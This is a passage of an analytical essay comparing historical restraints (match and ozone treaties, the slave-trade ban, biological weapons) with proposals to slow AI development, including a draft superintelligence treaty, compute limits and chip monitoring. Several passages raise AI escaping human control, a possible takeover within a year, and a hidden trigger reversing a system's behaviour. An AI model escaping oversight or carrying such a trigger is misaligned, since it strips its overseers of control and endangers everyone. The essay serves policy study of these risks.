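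Substitutes made it much cheaper to comply with the match and ozone treaties, but they rarely produced restraint by themselves. American buyers rejected safe matches until Congress taxed poisonous ones. Restraint was also possible without a substitute, as when Britain gave up the slave trade decades before its planters had indentured workers to replace the captives.

Verification fits the pattern least well. The match and ozone treaties worked without inspectors because outsiders could test a match or measure the air, but they could not check a closed laboratory this way. Detection was also useless without a penalty, as with Basel's looms and with the Soviet programme after the first defection.

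None of the eight cases included a deposit that members would lose if they broke the agreement, though this might help a restraint hold. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to require large deposits in advance from countries joining an environmental treaty. A deposit raises the penalty without requiring anyone to retaliate. Western governments were reluctant to retaliate even once they knew of the Soviet programme. However, somebody would still have to prove the violation, which nobody could do for most of the time the Soviet programme ran.

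### Assadi's three conditions

None of the cases had a world government, the first of the conditions that Assadi thinks could stop competition from deciding the future. Three did have an authority above the competitors, but these authorities varied greatly in strength. Assadi concedes that the line between a world government and strong coordination is blurred. He cannot say whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation. The Holy Roman Empire was much closer to that confederation than to Tokugawa Japan.

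The match treaty, the ozone treaty and the minimum tax are examples of Assadi's second condition, multilateral coordination, for which he cites the campaign against CFCs. The treaty against biological weapons was also an agreement between rivals, but it gave them no way to enforce it on one another.

The third condition is a defensive advantage, which Japan had. In Assadi's similar example, hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them until ships improved. The American renunciation of biological weapons also owes something to defence, since a country with a nuclear arsenal could accept a rival's lead in a less useful weapon.

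Britain's campaign against the slave trade fits none of the three neatly. Britain did not rule the other slave-trading countries, and few of them cooperated willingly. Instead, it used its naval superiority to impose a single rule on weaker states. This is a fourth way for a restraint to spread, but it probably would not prevent an evolutionary future, because the dominant state remains free to compete in every other respect.

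All eight cases are limited in the same way, because each concerns only one practice. To keep competition from deciding the future, societies would have to restrain every practice that could do serious damage. If there were ten such practices, and each restraint had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The odds are better if success with one practice helps with the next, as it did when the ozone treaty's members reused its fund and expert panels for HFCs. But a list of successful treaties does not by itself satisfy Assadi's second condition.

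### Whether only cheap restraints survive

Sceptics can object that societies keep only those restraints that require little sacrifice, and much of the record supports this view. Safe matches were only slightly more expensive, American officials saw little use for germ weapons, and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. Shorter working hours would have been far more expensive, and the treaty on them mostly failed.

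The slave trade is the main evidence on the other side. Kaufmann and Pape call a moral policy costly only if it leaves the country's own citizens worse off on balance and many of them realize it. Britain's campaign against the trade meets both conditions. Compensating slave owners was projected to require a 4 percent increase in all taxes for ten years, when the national debt was already about 225 percent of yearly output.

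The campaign also hurt Britain diplomatically. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France over searching ships helped push Britain into an alliance with Russia in 1845. They think this alliance made the tsar overconfident and so contributed to the Crimean War. That last step is speculative, but Britain did repeatedly offend two naval powers whose help it might have needed.

One such case refutes the claim that societies never accept an expensive restraint, but it doesn't show that they are likely to. Kaufmann and Pape consider it the only clear example of its kind, and they doubt that any society will often pay so much for a cause that benefits only foreigners. The cost was also bearable for a country with the world's strongest navy. No government in the eight cases knowingly kept a restraint for long after it threatened the state's survival. The shogunate, for example, signed a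 treaty the year after Perry's warships arrived.

The objection is also weak because it treats the cost of a restraint as fixed. The ozone treaty prompted a search for substitutes, which lowered the cost of complying. Its low cost was therefore partly a result of the agreement, not just a reason it survived. A fairer test uses the cost people expected when they made the agreement. By that measure, the treaty was a bigger commitment than it now seems, especially for countries where people were only beginning to buy refrigerators.

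### Limits that make a society stronger

Some famous examples of self-restraint do not belong among the counterexamples at all, because the societies that accepted the limits became more competitive.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how this happened in England. From 1603, the Stuart kings were always short of money and often forced wealthy subjects to lend to them. They repaid late and on terms they chose. James I borrowed £111,891 for one year in 1604–05, and in December 1609 he still owed £20,363 of it. Since the king could change any bargain after he had the money, few people lent willingly. On the eve of the revolution of 1688, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent a year, while the Dutch were raising £5 million in long-term loans at 4 percent.

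In that revolution Parliament replaced James II and took control of taxation. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter its agreements, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent money to the Crown. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade and 3 percent in the 1730s. A government that suddenly borrows much more would normally have to pay a higher rate, so lenders must have become much more confident of being repaid.

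North and Weingast believe England could not have beaten France in the wars that followed without this borrowing. They admit they cannot prove what would have happened under the Stuarts, since England's legal traditions and strong local economies might have produced a responsible government anyway. But even if they exaggerate the effect of 1688, the limits on the Crown did not weaken the country.

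Their account also explains why concern for reputation may not be enough to make a ruler keep a promise. A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but one who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about future loans. In the formula for staying bound, war reduces *r*, the future benefit a party loses by defecting. A restraint that depends on *r* alone is therefore most likely to fail when competition is fiercest.

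The spread of monogamous marriage is a more surprising example. About 85 percent of known human societies have allowed men to marry several women, and the rich and powerful men who gain most from this custom usually have the most influence over the rules. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) argue that monogamy spread because it helped whole societies compete. When a few men marry many women, other men cannot marry at all, and young unmarried men commit more crime. Under monogamy, more men marry and settle down, and rich men put their money into their children instead of looking for more wives.

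Henrich and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a study of polygamous Mormons in the nineteenth-century United States. In a sample of 90 households, the husbands had 183 wives, which left about 93 other men without one if the sexes were equal in number. The poor husbands had less than a tenth of the rich husbands' wealth, yet an average of 6.9 children per wife survived to age 15 in their families, compared with 5.5 in the rich ones. Henrich and colleagues think the rich men were spending on new wives what they might have spent on their children.

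Other researchers explain monogamy without appealing to competition between societies. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* finds, using data on individuals from 29 populations, that unequal farming societies had many poor men and few who could afford a second wife, and that each extra wife added less to a rich man's number of descendants. *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy* proposes that in large groups, sexually transmitted infections reduced the fertility of men with several partners, but there are almost no historical data to test this. The first explanation has better evidence, but neither accounts well for modern laws against polygamy, such as Japan's in 1880 and China's in 1953, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to countries imitating the West.

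If North and Weingast are right, and Henrich and colleagues are too, both limits restrained powerful individuals and strengthened the society around them. Competition between societies would then have helped spread the limits, so they are examples of selection at work. They still refute the cruder idea that competition always rewards people for abandoning rules. But societies can rely on such a limit only while it remains an advantage. For example, Henrich and colleagues expect polygamy to do better where groups compete by sending many young men on raids.

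Some of the eight restraints also became advantageous. Staying outside the ozone treaty eventually meant losing trade with most of the world, and a haven that drops its top-up tax gives away revenue. Unlike England's cheap loans, these advantages last only while other governments keep to an agreement. Each country now has a selfish reason to comply, but these cases still count against the claim that competition forces a result on everyone, because people chose the rules that made undercutting unprofitable.

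### How much a few centuries can show

One could still object that the restraints have not lasted long enough to mean much. By the growth formula, a practice that started with 1 percent of the total would need an advantage of at least 2.1 percent a year to reach half within the 219 years of Britain's ban. A practice with a weaker advantage would need longer to displace those who held back.

But the formula applies only when some actors have adopted the practice and are growing. If every country gives up a chemical, no adopter is left to outgrow the rest. A universal restraint can fail only when somebody defects, so how long it lasts depends on the chance of a collapse in any given year. If that chance is a constant 1 percent, the restraint has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. We therefore cannot tell from a century of success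 whether a restraint is permanent. Assadi similarly points out that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the earth can no longer support life.

The yearly risk may not stay constant, however. It could fall as people lose interest in the practice. Kaufmann and Pape think Britain's campaign permanently changed international morality, and hardly anyone today wants the Atlantic slave trade back. Assadi notes that constitutions and religions have preserved some of their founders' choices for a very long time, even though those choices apparently weren't always the most competitive. The risk could also rise, for instance if incomes fell back towards subsistence.

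The objection is therefore a sound warning against expecting restraints to last forever, but it matters much less where people need a restraint only for a limited time. The ban on poisonous matches had to survive competition only until safe matches were cheap and familiar, which took decades rather than millennia.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

The eight cases, including the failures, are also well known, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often restraint works.

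Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that relying on well-known cases makes people too pessimistic about restraint. People remember new weapons and broken treaties better than machines that nobody built, and when historians do notice an abandoned project, they often assume it could never have worked. The abandoned projects he mentions include a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though he says many of the cases need much more study.

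Some of the proposed cases of restraint are doubtful. Maas's essay lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which village gun registers contradict. It also lists the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device introduced in 1733, but apparently nobody had thought of it earlier, in which case nobody was choosing not to use it. English sawmills are a stranger example, since people avoided building them for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but critics reply that poor batteries are a much more likely reason. They also point out that many of his cases involve only one or two countries, so the technology may have advanced just as fast elsewhere.

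Maas anticipates part of this criticism. He grants that motives are hard to separate and that some projects ended because of cost, political infighting or doubts that they would work. He argues only that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in a few cases, which is probably correct.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter standard. Its main list covers technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but gave up because of ethical concerns or risks to others. One entry is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But geoengineering is a poor test of whether restraint can survive competition, because a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so a country that holds back does not fall behind them.

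The record of nuclear weapons programmes, which includes the successful ones, comes close to a full list of attempts, and such a list would be the best answer to the charge of selective memory. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that governments started or considered. Governments abandoned most of these, even though the advantage of having a bomb was large and widely understood. The count does not measure restraint directly, because some governments could not afford a bomb, and others gave it up under pressure or relied on an ally's weapons.

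Historians have probably also forgotten many failed restraints, such as local bans on machines that a neighbouring town allowed. Nobody knows whether more failures or more successes have been forgotten, so nobody can say how often restraints succeed.

Comparisons within a single famous case suffer less from this problem, because the case contains both a success and a failure. Examples include Nixon's different decisions on germ and chemical weapons, and the different outcomes of the match and working-hours treaties.

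## What the record implies for AI

Some of the conditions that supported past restraints also exist for AI. A few companies build the most capable systems, and they depend on chips that few manufacturers can make. But AI seems likely to offer a much larger advantage than most of the advantages governments gave up in the eight cases, and it is developing too fast for the kind of treaty-making that eventually got rid of poisonous matches.

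### Which supports AI has

The small number of developers probably helps most. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most of the developers that matter are therefore subject to either the American or the Chinese government, and each government can bind its own companies without a treaty.

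The American government used this power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. They were off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The company pointed out that the weakness that prompted the order could be reproduced in rival systems. A state can evidently stop one company within days, but stopping one company does little to contain a capability that several have.

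Governments can count the chips used to train AI, because a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors. In this respect, AI looks more like CFCs, which came from chemical plants, than like germ weapons, which a vaccine institute can make. But the supply of chips can spread. Amir notes that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Those controls were a poor test of restraint, because they were meant to slow China down, not to reward it for holding back. By contrast, a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by joining the treaty.

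AI lacks the visible harm that built support for the match and ozone treaties, when diseased jaws and the ozone hole showed that damage was already happening. The worst fear about AI is losing control of a system more capable than its makers, and by then a treaty would be too late. For now governments have to rely on experts, who are worried but divided. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

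AI also has no full substitute. The equivalent of the safe match would be a system as capable as its rivals, slightly more expensive and reliably under human control, but nobody has shown how to build such a system that surpasses people at everything. Governments signed the ozone treaty before the main replacement for CFCs was on sale in commercial quantities, which suggests that a limit on AI may not need a substitute ready in advance. But chemists could test whether a new gas destroyed ozone, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a very capable AI will stay under control. Existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars are a partial substitute, because they would still provide many of AI's benefits under a limit on new models.

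The remaining supports are checking and enforcement. Inspectors can find a building full of chips, but they would struggle to find a better training method, which a researcher can memorize. The United States and China together could press most other countries to accept a restraint, much as Britain pressed Portugal and Brazil to end their slave trades. But neither can force the other, and Britain's campaign stalled whenever it faced a country of comparable power.

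### A much faster advantage

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) collects estimates of how quickly AI has been improving. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of three.

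The growth formula converts these factors into lengths of time. If those who hold back do not grow at all, *a* is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor.

| What grows | Yearly factor | *a* | Years from 1 percent to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' sugar relative to Britain's, 1805–50 | 1.04 | 0.043 | 107 |
| Training computation | 4.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 |
| The same, with better algorithms | over 10 | over 2.3 | under 2.0 |
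| The same, with later improvements | over 30 | over 3.4 | under 1.4 |

The shift in sugar production that took 45 years would take about seven months at a thirtyfold yearly rate.

The comparison exaggerates the pressure on whole countries, because computation is only an input. A country with thirty times as much of it does not have thirty times the wealth or military strength. If AI added 10 percentage points to a country's yearly economic growth, adopters would need 46 years to go from 1 percent of total output to half. With 30 points, they would still need 15 years. Either growth advantage would be enormous by historical standards, but states would have more time to respond than companies do.

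If a developer stops while others continue, its lead determines how long it can pause before they catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that bound nobody else might last a couple of years. Both periods are shorter than the more than five years the match treaty took to come into force after it was signed.

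Technological change may also speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. A little over eight years passed between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the end of ordinary CFC production in industrial countries. At ten times the speed, more than eighty years' worth of technological change would happen in that time, while diplomats would still think and negotiate at the old rate. The paper cites Robert F. Kennedy's view that American leaders would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis with only 24 hours to decide.

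Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If Christiano is right, negotiating a treaty from scratch would probably take too long. Nixon went from reviewing germ weapons to renouncing them within a year, but he did not need anyone else's agreement.

### The case that nobody can stop the race

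In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview with extracts, Dafoe observes that researchers had important ideas about training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make those ideas useful. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to find whatever the leading laboratories had missed. On this view, the price of computing determines when a breakthrough happens, and restraining today's leaders works only until computing is cheap enough for others to make the breakthrough themselves.

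Dafoe still wants people to act, but to work where the results will last rather than where "the structure will resist your pressure with an equal counterpressure". He also thinks company policies are not enough and calls for coordinated international governance. He takes seriously the idea that very capable AI could negotiate well enough to solve the problem of competition for us, but gives reasons for doubt. AI systems could be worse than people at reading one another, and a hidden trigger could reverse a system's behaviour without warning.

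Amir accepts that the race will continue but thinks governments can still control how they run it. A pause would require each side to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival has done the same. He prefers rules that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them. One is that a human must authorize any use of lethal force, because an army that lets its machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. The other is that the major powers need a direct line for crises involving automated systems.

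The hotline fits this description well. The rule on lethal force is less secure, because Amir himself says that AI compresses decisions from hours into minutes. If waiting for a human decision loses battles, an army gains by breaking the rule, so the rule requires the same trust between rivals as a pause.

Amodei also believes in steering AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. The historical cases can test only the claim that a halt is infeasible. They show that rivals have sometimes held back together, but never from something that both expected to decide which of them would dominate.

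### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a binding limit would require. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safe. That could take decades. They argue that even a 10 percent risk of human extinction would justify such a limit.

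The draft prohibits using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to rule out training new models on the scale of two from 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Developers could keep using existing models.

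To check compliance, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls that can be built into them.

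The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, because a cap on computation alone would soon stop working. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²² after about 4.2 years, and nobody would monitor it. A single invention could shorten that time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate. This same process makes Dafoe doubt that restraints can last long, and Scher and colleagues try to stop it by banning the research.

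That part of the draft is the hardest to enforce. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and argues that this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed many scientists and still stayed largely hidden until one of its directors defected. However, a secret AI project would eventually need many chips to use its discoveries, unless those discoveries made the chips unnecessary.

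A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it, impose sanctions, and as a last resort disrupt a project by other means. They could also offer reluctant countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. The ozone treaty used similar trade measures and side payments, but without a threat of force.

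Whether two rivals would keep such a bargain depends mostly on what they believe they would gain by cheating. In the condition for staying bound, *g* ≤ *p*(*s* + *r*), the gain *g* is so large for a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting control of the world that hardly any penalty could match it. A government convinced that superintelligence would destroy its makers has nothing to gain and would hold back with little inspection. The American officials who found no military use for germ weapons were in a similar position. Persuading governments that they have little to gain by cheating may therefore do more to sustain such a treaty than verification can.

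Scher and colleagues admit that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency and confidence-building. They also concede that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hand governments powers they could abuse. They think the plan would work if governments adopted it now, but less well after more progress in algorithms or a move to methods that need fewer chips.

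The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a less restrictive plan. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. They paired volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each volunteer played a company racing another to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner received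 100 points, or each player received 50 in a tie.

The risk of unsafe play fell on the player who chose it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds that player had played unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always played safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe would each expect about 61 points at the lowest risk level, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. But a player could win the whole prize with a single unsafe round against a rival who always played safe. Participants often chose unsafe development in all three groups, even the one with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

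Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that cautious people would play more safely than bold ones. Neither prediction held. In an exploratory analysis, they found that participants' choices followed the course of the race more closely than the level of risk. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of making an unsafe choice next were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just made one.

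Unsafe play was linked more reliably to the rival's last move than to being behind. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had just played safe, the odds of unsafe play were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the odds fell slightly with each step behind. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much competition contributed to the risk-taking.

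Still, the pattern fits anticipation, and participants were also more likely to return to safe play after their rival made a safe move. Each choice depended on the whole race up to that point, however, so the study cannot show that the rival's last move caused the participant's next choice. Unlike real AI companies, participants could see each other's moves perfectly. Each participant also bore only their own risk, while an AI accident could hurt people who never joined the race.

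### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on risks can keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had disagreed two days earlier. Public agreement required no sacrifice from the other companies, and the abolitionists of 1807 also expected their rivals to follow quickly.

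Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

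*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between his company and its rivals, while Lifland considers how much later the danger arrives. A company that holds back alone can give up a noticeable part of its lead while delaying the danger very little.

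Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two groups have estimated what such waits would achieve.

| Waiting period | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: AI better than top experts at nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
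|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland does not independently confirm Lifland's figures. They explain that during a wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland assumes that companies keep up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

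The mathematician Olle Häggström considers all this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Investors also seem to have thought it a small sacrifice. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

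Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, some restraint attracts talent, much as limits on the English Crown attracted lenders, and spreads through competition. But he is describing his own company, and the mechanism probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice.

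### Laws and talks with China

A law could hold all American AI companies to the same limit, as the Fair Labor Standards Act did with the mill states. Amodei's proposals were still an early outline at the end of November 2026. They would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Governments could block a dangerous model, and a waiting period would limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei says the White House has already encouraged steps like independent evaluation in an accord with the industry.

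Lifland supports most of this but doubts that domestic law is enough. He expects safe superintelligence to need many years of slower progress, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research at once, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons lends some support to going first, since it helped make a treaty possible, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty and cheated.

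The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but the talks do not yet concern limits. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold further talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

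On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on a new round of US-China AI talks had started. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, listed more basic questions, including what counts as a serious risk and how quickly each side must report one. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

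A warning channel could matter even though it restrains nobody, because the fear that a rival is secretly ahead can drive a race by itself. Each honest report would also make the next one easier to believe. A trusted channel might at least have given Soviet leaders a reason to question the false reports that the United States was continuing its germ weapons programme.

### Unsafe AI and value erosion

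Nearly all these proposals concern unsafe AI, meaning systems that escape human control or help people do great harm. This problem is fairly similar to the historical cases because lawmakers can define a practice, such as training runs above a certain size, and point to a specific danger. The danger also extends to whoever defects. Match factory owners did not usually get phossy jaw, but the owners of a company that lost control of a superintelligent system could die with everyone else.

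Value erosion could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose firms that hand management decisions to AI outcompete firms that keep people in charge, and armies and governments then hand over their decisions too. The adopters gain, at least at first. Nobody cheats, no accident alarms the public, and each step looks sensible to the person taking it.

Few of the eight cases test a restraint on anything so broad. The closest is probably the 1919 treaty on working hours, which was meant to protect people's time despite a real loss of production, but it mostly failed. The guild weavers lost their way of life to the ribbon loom. Tokugawa Japan protected a whole social order from outside influence, but it had a single government and was surrounded by sea. Britain's ban on the slave trade is better evidence that a society will pay heavily for something it values, though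 it concerned one practice that people could name and prohibit.

A treaty against superintelligence would only partly help. The draft by Scher and colleagues deliberately leaves existing AI in use, so a company could still replace its managers with today's models, and its competitors might feel they had to follow. Countries would probably have more time to respond to this than to unsafe AI, because differences in economic growth take effect more slowly than a race between laboratories. But a limit on replacing managers with AI would be difficult to enforce. An inspector can count chips, but could hardly tell from outside whether a firm's managers make their own decisions or approve everything an AI recommends.
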